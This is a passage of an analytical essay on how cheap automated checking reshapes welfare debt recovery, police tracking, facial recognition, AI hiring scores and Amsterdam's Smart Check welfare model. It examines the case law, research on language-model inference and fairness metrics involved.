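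Tribunal members set aside a number of the debts because averaging could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases and continued the scheme. It stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared such a debt invalid. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The scheme never reached its projected savings, partly because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them.

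Volume was only part of the cause, since averaging would have been unlawful for 20,000 people too. But the department did not have enough staff to question the employers in 783,000 cases, so it could reach that volume only with a method that skipped that step.

### Cost as an unwritten limit

Before Robodebt, several hundred thousand Australians a year did not have to account for old wages because the government lacked the budget to check them, though no law protected them from being asked. The legal scholar Harry Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls this kind of barrier a latent structural constraint. Unlike a fence, which is an explicit structural constraint built to keep people out, a latent constraint exists because the current state of technology happens to make an activity too difficult or expensive to do widely.

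Surden's example is court records, which are public and can contain social security numbers and financial details. When the records were on paper, anyone who wanted these details had to visit the records office, request large files and read through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did, so lawmakers had little reason to restrict access. Once courts put searchable records online, a stranger could find the same details in seconds. Surden calls this a "rights-shift", in which people lose a protection just as they would if a legislature repealed a privacy law, but without a vote or debate.

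So the lack of a rule against an activity is poor evidence that lawmakers approved of it. They may never have considered it because it was too expensive to do on a scale that mattered. Even if an agency's lawyers are right that no rule forbids checking everybody, that doesn't show that the public accepted it.

These barriers also prevent harmless and useful activities, such as a historian's search through those same court files, and Surden doesn't argue that every barrier was worth keeping. When one disappears, lawmakers can decide which activities to forbid and leave the rest alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, for example, recommended restoring a six-year limit on court action to recover welfare debts.

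The same question has reached the US Supreme Court in cases about tracking suspects. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search, though for different reasons. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks used to take a large team, so police did it only in unusually important investigations.

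*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) supplies the figures that Alito did not give, using an FBI agent's pay and benefits of about $50 an hour and the fees that phone companies charged the police.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
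| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

Police could track 770 cars by GPS, or more than 6,000 phones through Sprint, for the price of tailing one car. The estimates leave out equipment costs and the time agents spend studying the data, so the real difference is smaller, but these omissions can hardly explain a gap this large.

Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. This fits the court's earlier decisions. In the 1980s the justices allowed police to follow cars on public roads with a beeper, which cuts the cost of a covert tail by only a little over half. GPS tracking costs far less than a tenth as much as a covert tail. When police track a whole population at once, the cost per person approaches zero,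 so under the rule mass tracking always violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Bankston and Soltani quote Judge Richard Posner, who thought it premature to assume that mass tracking was merely an efficient alternative to "hiring another 10 million police officers to tail every vehicle".

Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It could also miss a large total drop in cost if courts compare each technique only with the one before it. Suppose the hourly cost of tracking falls from $275 to $100, then to $35, then to $12. No single drop is tenfold, but tracking has become about 23 times cheaper. Others will object that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is welcome, but that a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits to prevent abuse.

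In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government argued that a robbery suspect had no claim to privacy in the location records his phone carriers kept, because he had shared that information with a company. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion rejected this, noting how cheap and easy phone tracking is compared with traditional methods. An officer tailing a car learns where it goes from that day on, while phone records also let police look back over months or years. The records cover nearly everybody, so police don't need to have suspected the person at the time. The court therefore treated them as different in kind from the limited business records in its older cases. It held that police carry out a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location from a phone company, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026)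 summarises the decision.

On June 29, 2026, the court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had identified a bank robber with a geofence warrant, which they use to ask a company, in this case Google, which phones were in a certain area at a certain time. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* points out that a traditional warrant begins with a suspect. With a geofence warrant, police begin with a place instead, and almost everyone whose phone was there will be innocent.

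The Supreme Court held, six to three, that obtaining Okello Chatrie's location data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Police had sought only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), so obtaining location data can be a search even if it doesn't cover days of someone's movements. Justice Alito, who had accepted relatively short tracking on public streets in *Jones*, dissented.

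The court left it to the lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. Requiring a warrant restores some of the effort that technology removed, because an officer has to persuade a judge each time, but it doesn't limit how many warrants police can get. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period. A cap would force police to choose their cases again, as they had to when searches took more effort. It could also block a justified search late in the period, so it would probably need exceptions for emergencies.

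### What cheap data changed in Los Angeles

Court cases show what police are allowed to do with easily collected data, but little about how it changes their daily work. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne studied the Los Angeles Police Department for over two and a half years, riding in patrol cars and interviewing staff at a regional intelligence centre. She concluded that data analysis amplified some existing practices and fundamentally transformed others.

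The risk scores look most like amplification. Officers had always formed opinions about who was dangerous, and the department now supplemented these with points. People with high scores were more likely to be stopped, and the stops raised their scores further, according to University of Texas at Austin's *The emergence of big data policing*. An officer's hunch can reinforce itself in the same way, but a shared score leads every officer to suspect the same people. The department also used software to predict where crime would occur, whereas officers had previously mostly responded to reports of it.

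Automatic alerts are harder to describe as more of what police already did. Officers normally had to query a database themselves, for example by entering a licence plate during a traffic stop. That took a little effort and usually some reason to be interested in the driver. With alerts, officers could ask the system to notify them whenever a particular person or warrant turned up in the data. Brayne found that this let police systematically watch an unprecedented number of people. The databases also came to include people who had never had direct contact with the police. The department merged separate data systems as well, which can reveal things about a person that no single record contains.

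Brayne studied one department and described how officers used the systems, but she did not measure how many people they wrongly stopped. Her findings still help test the like-for-like assumption, because they show that one purchase can affect parts of a job differently. A police chief who says the new system only helps officers do what they always did may be largely right about the risk scores and wrong about the alerts.

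### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, makes a stronger case that a task can stay much the same when each check takes little effort. Its live facial recognition cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. If the system finds a match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person. This led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which describes those caught as criminals wanted by the police or the courts. On this view, the technology only speeds up a search that officers would be making anyway from photographs and memory.

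The error figures support the Metropolitan Police. In 2025 the cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces and the force made 1,010 arrests, about three for every 10,000 faces, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. After winning a court challenge to its use of live facial recognition, the force said total arrests had passed 2,100 and it had recorded 12 false alerts in the previous year. If each of the 1,010 arrests began with a correct alert, about 99% of alerts were correct.

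The invented agency's precision dropped sharply when its base rate fell to 5%. The base rate on London's streets is far lower, yet precision stayed high because the cameras wrongly flag fewer than one face in 250,000. At the agency's false positive rate of 10%, the cameras would have produced about 350,000 false alerts. Wrong flags don't have to outnumber correct ones when everybody is checked, provided that the false positive rate is much lower than the base rate.

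These figures don't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, and an arrest isn't a conviction. In the force's annual report to September 2025, eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. Ten cases are too few to establish or rule out racial bias.

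Precision can also fall when police use the same kind of technology in a different place. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at busy London railway stations and got only one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The rate of false alerts per face was about as low as on the streets, but precision was zero. At the Metropolitan Police's 2025 rate, scanning the same number of faces would have led to about 95 arrests.

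Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, objects to the scanning itself and calls it a "digital police line-up". Under the old method, an officer might glance at a crowd and look closely at one or two people. The cameras check everyone who comes into view, and in 2025 they scanned roughly 3,500 faces for each arrest. Though the purpose may be the same, the system handles different cases and far more of them. The force can answer that the intrusion on each passer-by is small. In its trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, a district of south London, the system deleted the images of people who didn't match, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. That differs from the phone records in *Carpenter*, which let police reconstruct a person's movements long afterwards.

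Cost partly determines how long the task stays limited to wanted people. The Croydon trial ran from October 2025 to March 2026 with cameras on lampposts and similar structures instead of in dedicated vans. It scanned 470,000 faces, with one false alert, and led to 173 arrests, or one every 35 minutes of operation, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. Some of those arrested were wanted for kidnap or rape, while 37 arrests were for breaching conditions set by a court. Recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, but without a comparison area nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

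Adding a name to a watchlist takes almost no effort, so the force could easily extend the search to people wanted for less and less serious matters. For now, it still has to send an officer to stop each person the cameras flag, so the number of officers limits how many alerts it can act on. Robodebt had no such limit, because its system could raise a debt against someone who hadn't answered a letter without anyone looking at the case.

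## Learning things about people that the old task never revealed

The cameras in London check far more faces than officers could, but only for a match with the watchlist. Other systems extract more information about each person than staff did, even from the same documents. That changes the information used, another of the six properties, although the organisation hasn't asked anyone for anything new.

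In hiring, for example, a recruiter who reads a CV looks for qualifications and relevant jobs. Software can compare the same CV with millions of others and predict how long the applicant will stay. It can also guess at a personality trait from an interview recording, or at someone's age or country of birth from their message history. The recruiter often sees only a single score, so she can't tell which of these guesses went into it.

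Recruiters also infer things about applicants. A graduation year reveals an applicant's age, and a surname may suggest where their family comes from. But software can combine clues too weak for a person to notice, and it can do so for every applicant.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and 100 of them have had a serious illness in recent years. Forty of those 100 have a gap of six months or more in their CVs. So do 90 of the other 900, who were travelling or looking after children. A gap alone is weak evidence of illness, because only 40 of the 130 applicants with a gap, or 31%, have been ill. Now suppose that half of the ill applicants also moved from full-time to part-time work, compared with a tenth of the others, and that within each group the move is unrelated to the gap. Then 20 ill applicants and 9 others have both features, so 69% of applicants with both have been ill.

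The model can use this without a field for illness. If employers hired fewer people with those two features in the past, it will learn to give them low scores, including the nine who were never ill. Plaintiffs suing Workday, another maker of hiring software, similarly allege that its tools treat employment gaps linked to medical leave as a stand-in for disability. In June 2026 a federal judge let a disability claim proceed on that allegation, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the tools do this.

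An employer that wanted to know about applicants' health could collect new data, for example by adding a question to the form. Applicants would see the question and could object or refuse to answer. If the employer instead infers illness from their CVs, it doesn't have to ask them a question they could refuse.

Inferences are also harder to correct. An applicant can use her passport to correct a wrong date of birth, but she has no document to disprove a prediction that she will leave the job within a year. If the employer rejects her because of that prediction, nobody will find out whether it was right.

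### What language models infer from ordinary text

The standard experiment on this is *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether language models could work out people's personal details from their Reddit comments. The researchers took 520 public profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, and labelled them by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain", then gave the comments to nine models and asked each for its three best guesses.

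GPT-4, the most accurate of the nine models, matched the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). It got 86.2% of locations right, although it had no list of places to choose from. In the paper's example, a commuter complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". Drivers make this manoeuvre mainly in Melbourne, so the complaint reveals the city.

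The researchers needed about 112 hours for the labelling. They estimated that the models were 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper, so a model would take about half an hour to do the same work. The effort of reading through years of someone's comments used to protect that person's privacy, just as the trip to the records office protected people named in court files.

The 85.5% measures agreement with the researchers' labels, which they never checked with the Reddit users. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to mention personal details and dropped the labels they were unsure of. A model that had only a short cover letter from a random applicant would probably do worse. The models did have one disadvantage in the test, since they had only the text, while the researchers could also see which forum a comment came from and use a search engine.

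Deleting personal details before the software reads anything only partly solves the problem for an employer. Staab and colleagues tried this with a commercial tool that removed places, names, dates, ages and employers. It removed much of what people had stated outright but left most of what they had implied. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across attributes, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the labels the researchers had found easiest, but only from 69% to 62% for the hardest.

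Robin Staab and his co-authors later described a better defence in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025). One model guesses the writer's attributes, and another uses those guesses to find and rewrite the revealing phrases. This protected writers better than the standard tools and kept more of the text's meaning.

In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues went beyond inferring attributes and tried to identify the writers by matching their pseudonymous accounts with their other profiles. At a precision of 90%, their method found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without language models found almost none.

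These experiments show that an employer who gives a model free text can't assume the model will use only what the applicant meant to disclose. None of them shows that employers use models to learn what applicants didn't mean to disclose.

### The Eightfold lawsuit

Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI on January 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The company's customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the American law on credit bureaus and background checks. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Workday case, they don't need to prove that the software discriminates.

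Eightfold's software gives each applicant a Match Score between 0 and 5. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) uses a post by one of the company's engineers to explain how the scoring works. A language model first compares the CV with the job description. Like a good recruiter, it can recognise that, for example, a machine learning engineer at a finance start-up and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.

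The software then calculates things that aren't in the CV, including the job titles the applicant is likely to hold in future, the chance that they would join a company like this one, and how closely they resemble high performers who have held the job. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and positions combines all this into a score. According to Eightfold's marketing, the outcomes it learns from include who got interviews, offers or jobs. So the model is trained at least partly to predict whether employers picked someone, which is different from whether that person did the job well.

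Under the act, a consumer report is information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" and is used in deciding whether they get credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. If the Match Score qualifies as a consumer report, an employer has to tell applicants about it in a separate document and get their permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the score, the employer also has to give them a copy of the report and a chance to dispute it.

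Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal in December 2025 through web pages with an Eightfold address. She says she received no such notice or report, and she wasn't invited to an interview. She can't tell whether a low score was the reason, because nobody showed her her score.

The plaintiffs and the company disagree about what data goes into the score. The plaintiffs allege that the company gathers social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. A company spokesperson denied scraping social media and said the tool "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" (Kulp, 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*).

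If that is true, it answers the allegation about collecting data but not the one about inference. The complaint also quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists, among the personal data the company uses, inferences about a person's "preferences, characteristics, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". Applicants did not intentionally share those. But a privacy policy describes what a company may do, so this one doesn't prove that each of those inferences affects the Match Score.

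In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act does not cover software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). On this view, the employer is still reading applications, with a better tool. When a recruiter writes "strong candidate" on a CV, her note isn't a consumer report, because her employer is making its own assessment. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold, an outside company, makes the assessment and sells it.

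Jon Polenberg, a trial lawyer, defends Eightfold in TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system. In his view, a firm that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in it, and neither does a firm whose software produces a score when an employer runs it. The comparison is weak on one point, because a database returns what the customer put in, while the Match Score contains information that neither the employer nor the applicant had beforehand.

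The source of the data may also matter. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that courts could treat the software as an internal scoring tool if it runs mostly on the employer's own data or forms part of the employer's own process. Some facts favour Eightfold here, since the employer specifies what the job requires and the score measures the applicant's fit with that job. But the model learned from other employers' hiring, and the plaintiffs say Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people for unrelated jobs. If so, an application is used to make decisions about strangers as well as about the applicant.

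The plaintiffs also cite federal guidance that no longer stands. In *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that third-party scores used in hiring are often subject to the act. The bureau withdrew the document in May 2025, eight months before the lawsuit, and listed it in *Withdrawn Guidance*. The employment law firm NT Lakis notes that the bureau told people not to rely on the withdrawn documents. The statute hasn't changed, so a court can still reach the same view on its own.

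The case has moved from a California state court to a federal one. In late April it was still at the pleading stage, with no ruling on the facts, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In September Epstein Becker Green still described it as a test of whether the act applies to such scores.

Even a victory might not help applicants much. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told Kulp that a law from an earlier era would bring only limited transparency, probably too little to ensure that these systems are fair. An applicant could have a wrong job title corrected, but it is less clear what she could dispute if every input is right and she simply resembles people whom employers used to reject.

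### Inferences and scores in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide in case C-184/20 whether this protection extends to sensitive facts that somebody could deduce from ordinary ones.

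Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and the country's ethics commission published such declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. That name can reveal the official's sexual orientation when combined with his own name, so the court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. In 2024 the court applied similar reasoning to online orders for pharmacy medicines in the *Lindenapotheke* case. It held that the orders are health data about the customer even though the medicine may be for someone else, so data can count as sensitive when the inference is only probable.

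An employer whose software infers illness from CV gaps thus can't defend itself by saying that no applicant mentioned an illness. But the court set no clear limit. Since a surname can suggest ethnic origin, a broad reading would make nearly every CV sensitive data.

The court ruled on credit scores in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her a general outline but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

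The GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the right would have had little effect, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that the person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

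SCHUFA's defence was similar to Eightfold's, but the European court looked at how much SCHUFA's customer relied on the score. By that reasoning, a recruiter who opens only the applications that score above 4 probably draws strongly on the score. If she reads every application and uses the score only to decide which to read first, it is less clear whether she does.

### A right to reasonable inferences

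These rulings cover sensitive inferences and decisive scores, but many inferences are neither. A prediction that an applicant will soon get bored, for example, is not sensitive and may not decide the outcome. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law gives people much less control over what organisations infer about them than over the data they provide.

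They propose a new right covering high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

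In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the employer might pass the reliability test, since applicants with both a gap and a move to part-time work are more likely to have been ill. It would still have to explain why past illness is an acceptable reason to reject someone, which an accuracy test alone would not require.

One objection is that "acceptable" and "relevant" have no agreed meaning, and the organisation writes its own justification. A company that has paid for a prediction will rarely conclude that it is unacceptable. Regulators would have to decide case by case which inferences are reasonable, and a small employer could hardly know in advance what they would decide. The objection has force, but much existing law is similarly vague, including the GDPR's requirement that processing be fair. A written justification would at least give a regulator or a rejected applicant something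 specific to contest.

Another objection is that recruiters draw unverifiable conclusions about people all the time without having to justify them. If the right applied only to software, an employer could avoid it by going back to recruiters' hunches, which may well be worse. That is a good reason to ask recruiters to explain their conclusions too.

### When the software learns nothing new

Suppose a hospital may employ only registered nurses. A clerk used to find the registration number on each application and look it up in the official register. Software now does this, returns "registered" or "not registered", and deletes everything else it read. It uses the same facts as the clerk did and infers nothing further. Employment lawyers at Epstein Becker Green draw a similar distinction between tools that score, rank or filter applicants and tools that only apply fixed criteria set by the employer,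 and they see the discrimination risk in the first kind.

The hospital could also do this with a language model that can guess every nurse's age and birthplace, as long as it asks the model only for the registration number and keeps only that number. If it asks the same model whether a nurse seems suitable, anything in the application may affect the answer.

The task can also change later, even if the software's output stays the same. If the hospital keeps the full applications and lets the vendor train a model on them, the nurses' data will help judge other people. In Europe, the hospital would then also have to consider whether this use is compatible with the purpose for which the nurses sent in their applications.

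## How errors move to different people: Amsterdam's welfare model

A vendor's accuracy figure measures how many errors a system makes, but not whom they affect. Suppose the benefits office holds a parallel run, a trial in which staff and a model separately decide the same 1,000 cases. For simplicity, assume every error is an investigation of a household with nothing wrong in its file. Staff make 100 errors and the model makes 80, and 30 households are affected by both.

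| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Staff wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The managers can truthfully report that errors fall by a fifth and that accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. But if the office switches to the model, it will investigate 50 blameless households that staff would have left alone. Another 70 households will escape an investigation.

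The accuracy figures are calculated from total errors, so they don't show how many households the model got wrong that staff got right. The model would be 92% accurate whether its 80 errors all fell on households that staff also got wrong, leaving nobody worse off, or all fell on households that staff got right, leaving 80 worse off.

Having 20 fewer errors may well justify the exchange, but that depends on who the households are. Suppose 40 of the 50 newly investigated households have recently moved to the country, and only 10 of the 70 spared ones have. Errors among newcomers then rise by 30, while errors among everyone else fall by 50. An office that looked only at the total would call this an improvement and not learn that errors among newcomers had risen.

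### Smart Check and its training data

Amsterdam measured its staff's errors before it tried to replace part of their work. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to the city's investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city policy adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

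In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. It was meant to send fewer people to the investigators, find problems in a larger share of those it sent, and be less biased than staff. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and prevent up to 125 people from facing debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared more about preventing the debts people incur when they are overpaid than about catching as many fraudsters as possible.

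Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, gives the most detailed account of the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to welfare investigators.

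The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. These were cases that staff had already found suspicious, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation, so the model could learn the staff's prejudices.

The training data also had a different mix of cases from real life. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, that 7% of real ones do, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 then means that 56% of training cases with that score deserved investigation, but only about 9% of real applications with the same score would. A threshold that looks cautious on the training data can therefore flag far too many people in practice.

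### Which errors count as unfair

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center story, it also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

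Staff had been biased too, but in the other direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than people of other nationalities. Replacing them with this model would have moved wrongful investigations towards men and migrants. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the old process.

That verdict depends on how one measures bias. The first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants allow at least four comparisons:

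| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged people, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged people, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

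Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, the share of flags that were mistakes (100% minus precision).

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) suggests choosing a measure based on whom the model's errors harm. A model that hands out help, such as a subsidy, harms the people it wrongly passes over. A model that triggers something unpleasant harms the people it wrongly picks out, so developers should compare false positives. The handbook lists the last three measures in the table for this second kind of model and adds that there is no agreement on which measure is best.

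For Smart Check, the city chose to measure the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. It wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations, and it thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The handbook points out that the chosen measure is also practical, because the city can calculate it from the number of wrong flags and the size of the group, without finding out which of the people it never investigated should have been.

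But blameless people in one group can still face a higher risk when the same share of each group's applicants is wrongly flagged. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. Suppose the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%, while the model kept finding as many real problems as before. Because only about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, their false positive rate (the share of blameless applicants who are flagged) would have been 34%, still well above the 26% for Dutch applicants.

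The gap in the false discovery rate would have nearly doubled, from 6 points to 12, because the city had made the groups more equal on the measure it cared about. With fewer wrong flags and as many correct ones, the non-Dutch rate would have dropped from 33% to 28%, while the Dutch rate stayed at about 40%.

The city could have equalised all four measures at once if both groups had deserved investigation equally often, but they didn't. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together, and one that never wrongly flagged anyone would score zero on the last three measures for both groups. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes from the difference between the groups that the conflict is mathematically guaranteed, and that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The conflict arises when developers redistribute a model's errors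 without making it much more accurate.

The 47% and 60% can't be the rates among ordinary welfare recipients, because they are far above the roughly 7% that staff flagged. They also depend on officials' judgements of what deserved investigation, so part of the difference between the groups may come from how officials judged each group.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to correct the first model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. It gave more weight to Western nationals whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western nationals whose cases hadn't, and less weight to the rest. Nationality wasn't one of the model's 15 features, but some of them were related to it. After the reweighting, the model relied less on patterns that had made non-Western applicants look suspicious.

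In the city's tests, this worked. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal testing also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center story.

However, the city had not tried to correct other biases, and one of them grew. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened the gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected that a model that is fair to migrants as a whole can still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases become harder to detect as the groups get smaller.

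The city nevertheless went ahead with a live pilot, and this time the model's flags had consequences. The city explained on the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the city's page dates the pilot from April to July. It processed nearly 1,600 applications.

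The errors shifted again, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. Caseworkers had also been more likely to wrongly flag these two groups, while the first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

The pilot also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and Lighthouse Reports found that flagged applications were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than under the old process. The number of investigations probably rose because the threshold was too low, as one would expect after training on data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold, but nobody has established why the bias changed direction.

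### A pilot with nothing to compare it to

The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 in ways that would have led caseworkers, too, to make more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals. The city could have checked this by having caseworkers screen the same applications without seeing the model's flags. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

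The Pulitzer Center story reports instead that a human would review each application alongside the model. The Algorithm Register page suggests how both descriptions could be partly right. An enforcement officer checked each flagged application before a full investigation, and other staff handled the rest and could still refer them. People therefore looked at the applications only after the model had sorted them, so their decisions couldn't show what caseworkers would have done on their own.

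This also makes it hard to settle a disagreement about how well the pilot went. Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found no such improvement. Any comparison of the model with staff has to compare the pilot's applicants with the different people staff screened earlier.

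The Openresearch.amsterdam account calls the analysis of bias inconclusive, and the pilot's size is one reason to take that seriously. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, a difference of about 22%. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The real numbers of wrong flags may have been higher or lower, but a pilot of this size can easily produce a worrying difference that is partly due to chance, or miss a real one.

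The city's method of counting wrong flags is another source of doubt. It counted a flag as wrong if officials decided that the application hadn't deserved investigation. If officials cleared Dutch applicants more readily, more of the flags on Dutch applicants would count as wrong, even if the model had made no more mistakes about them.

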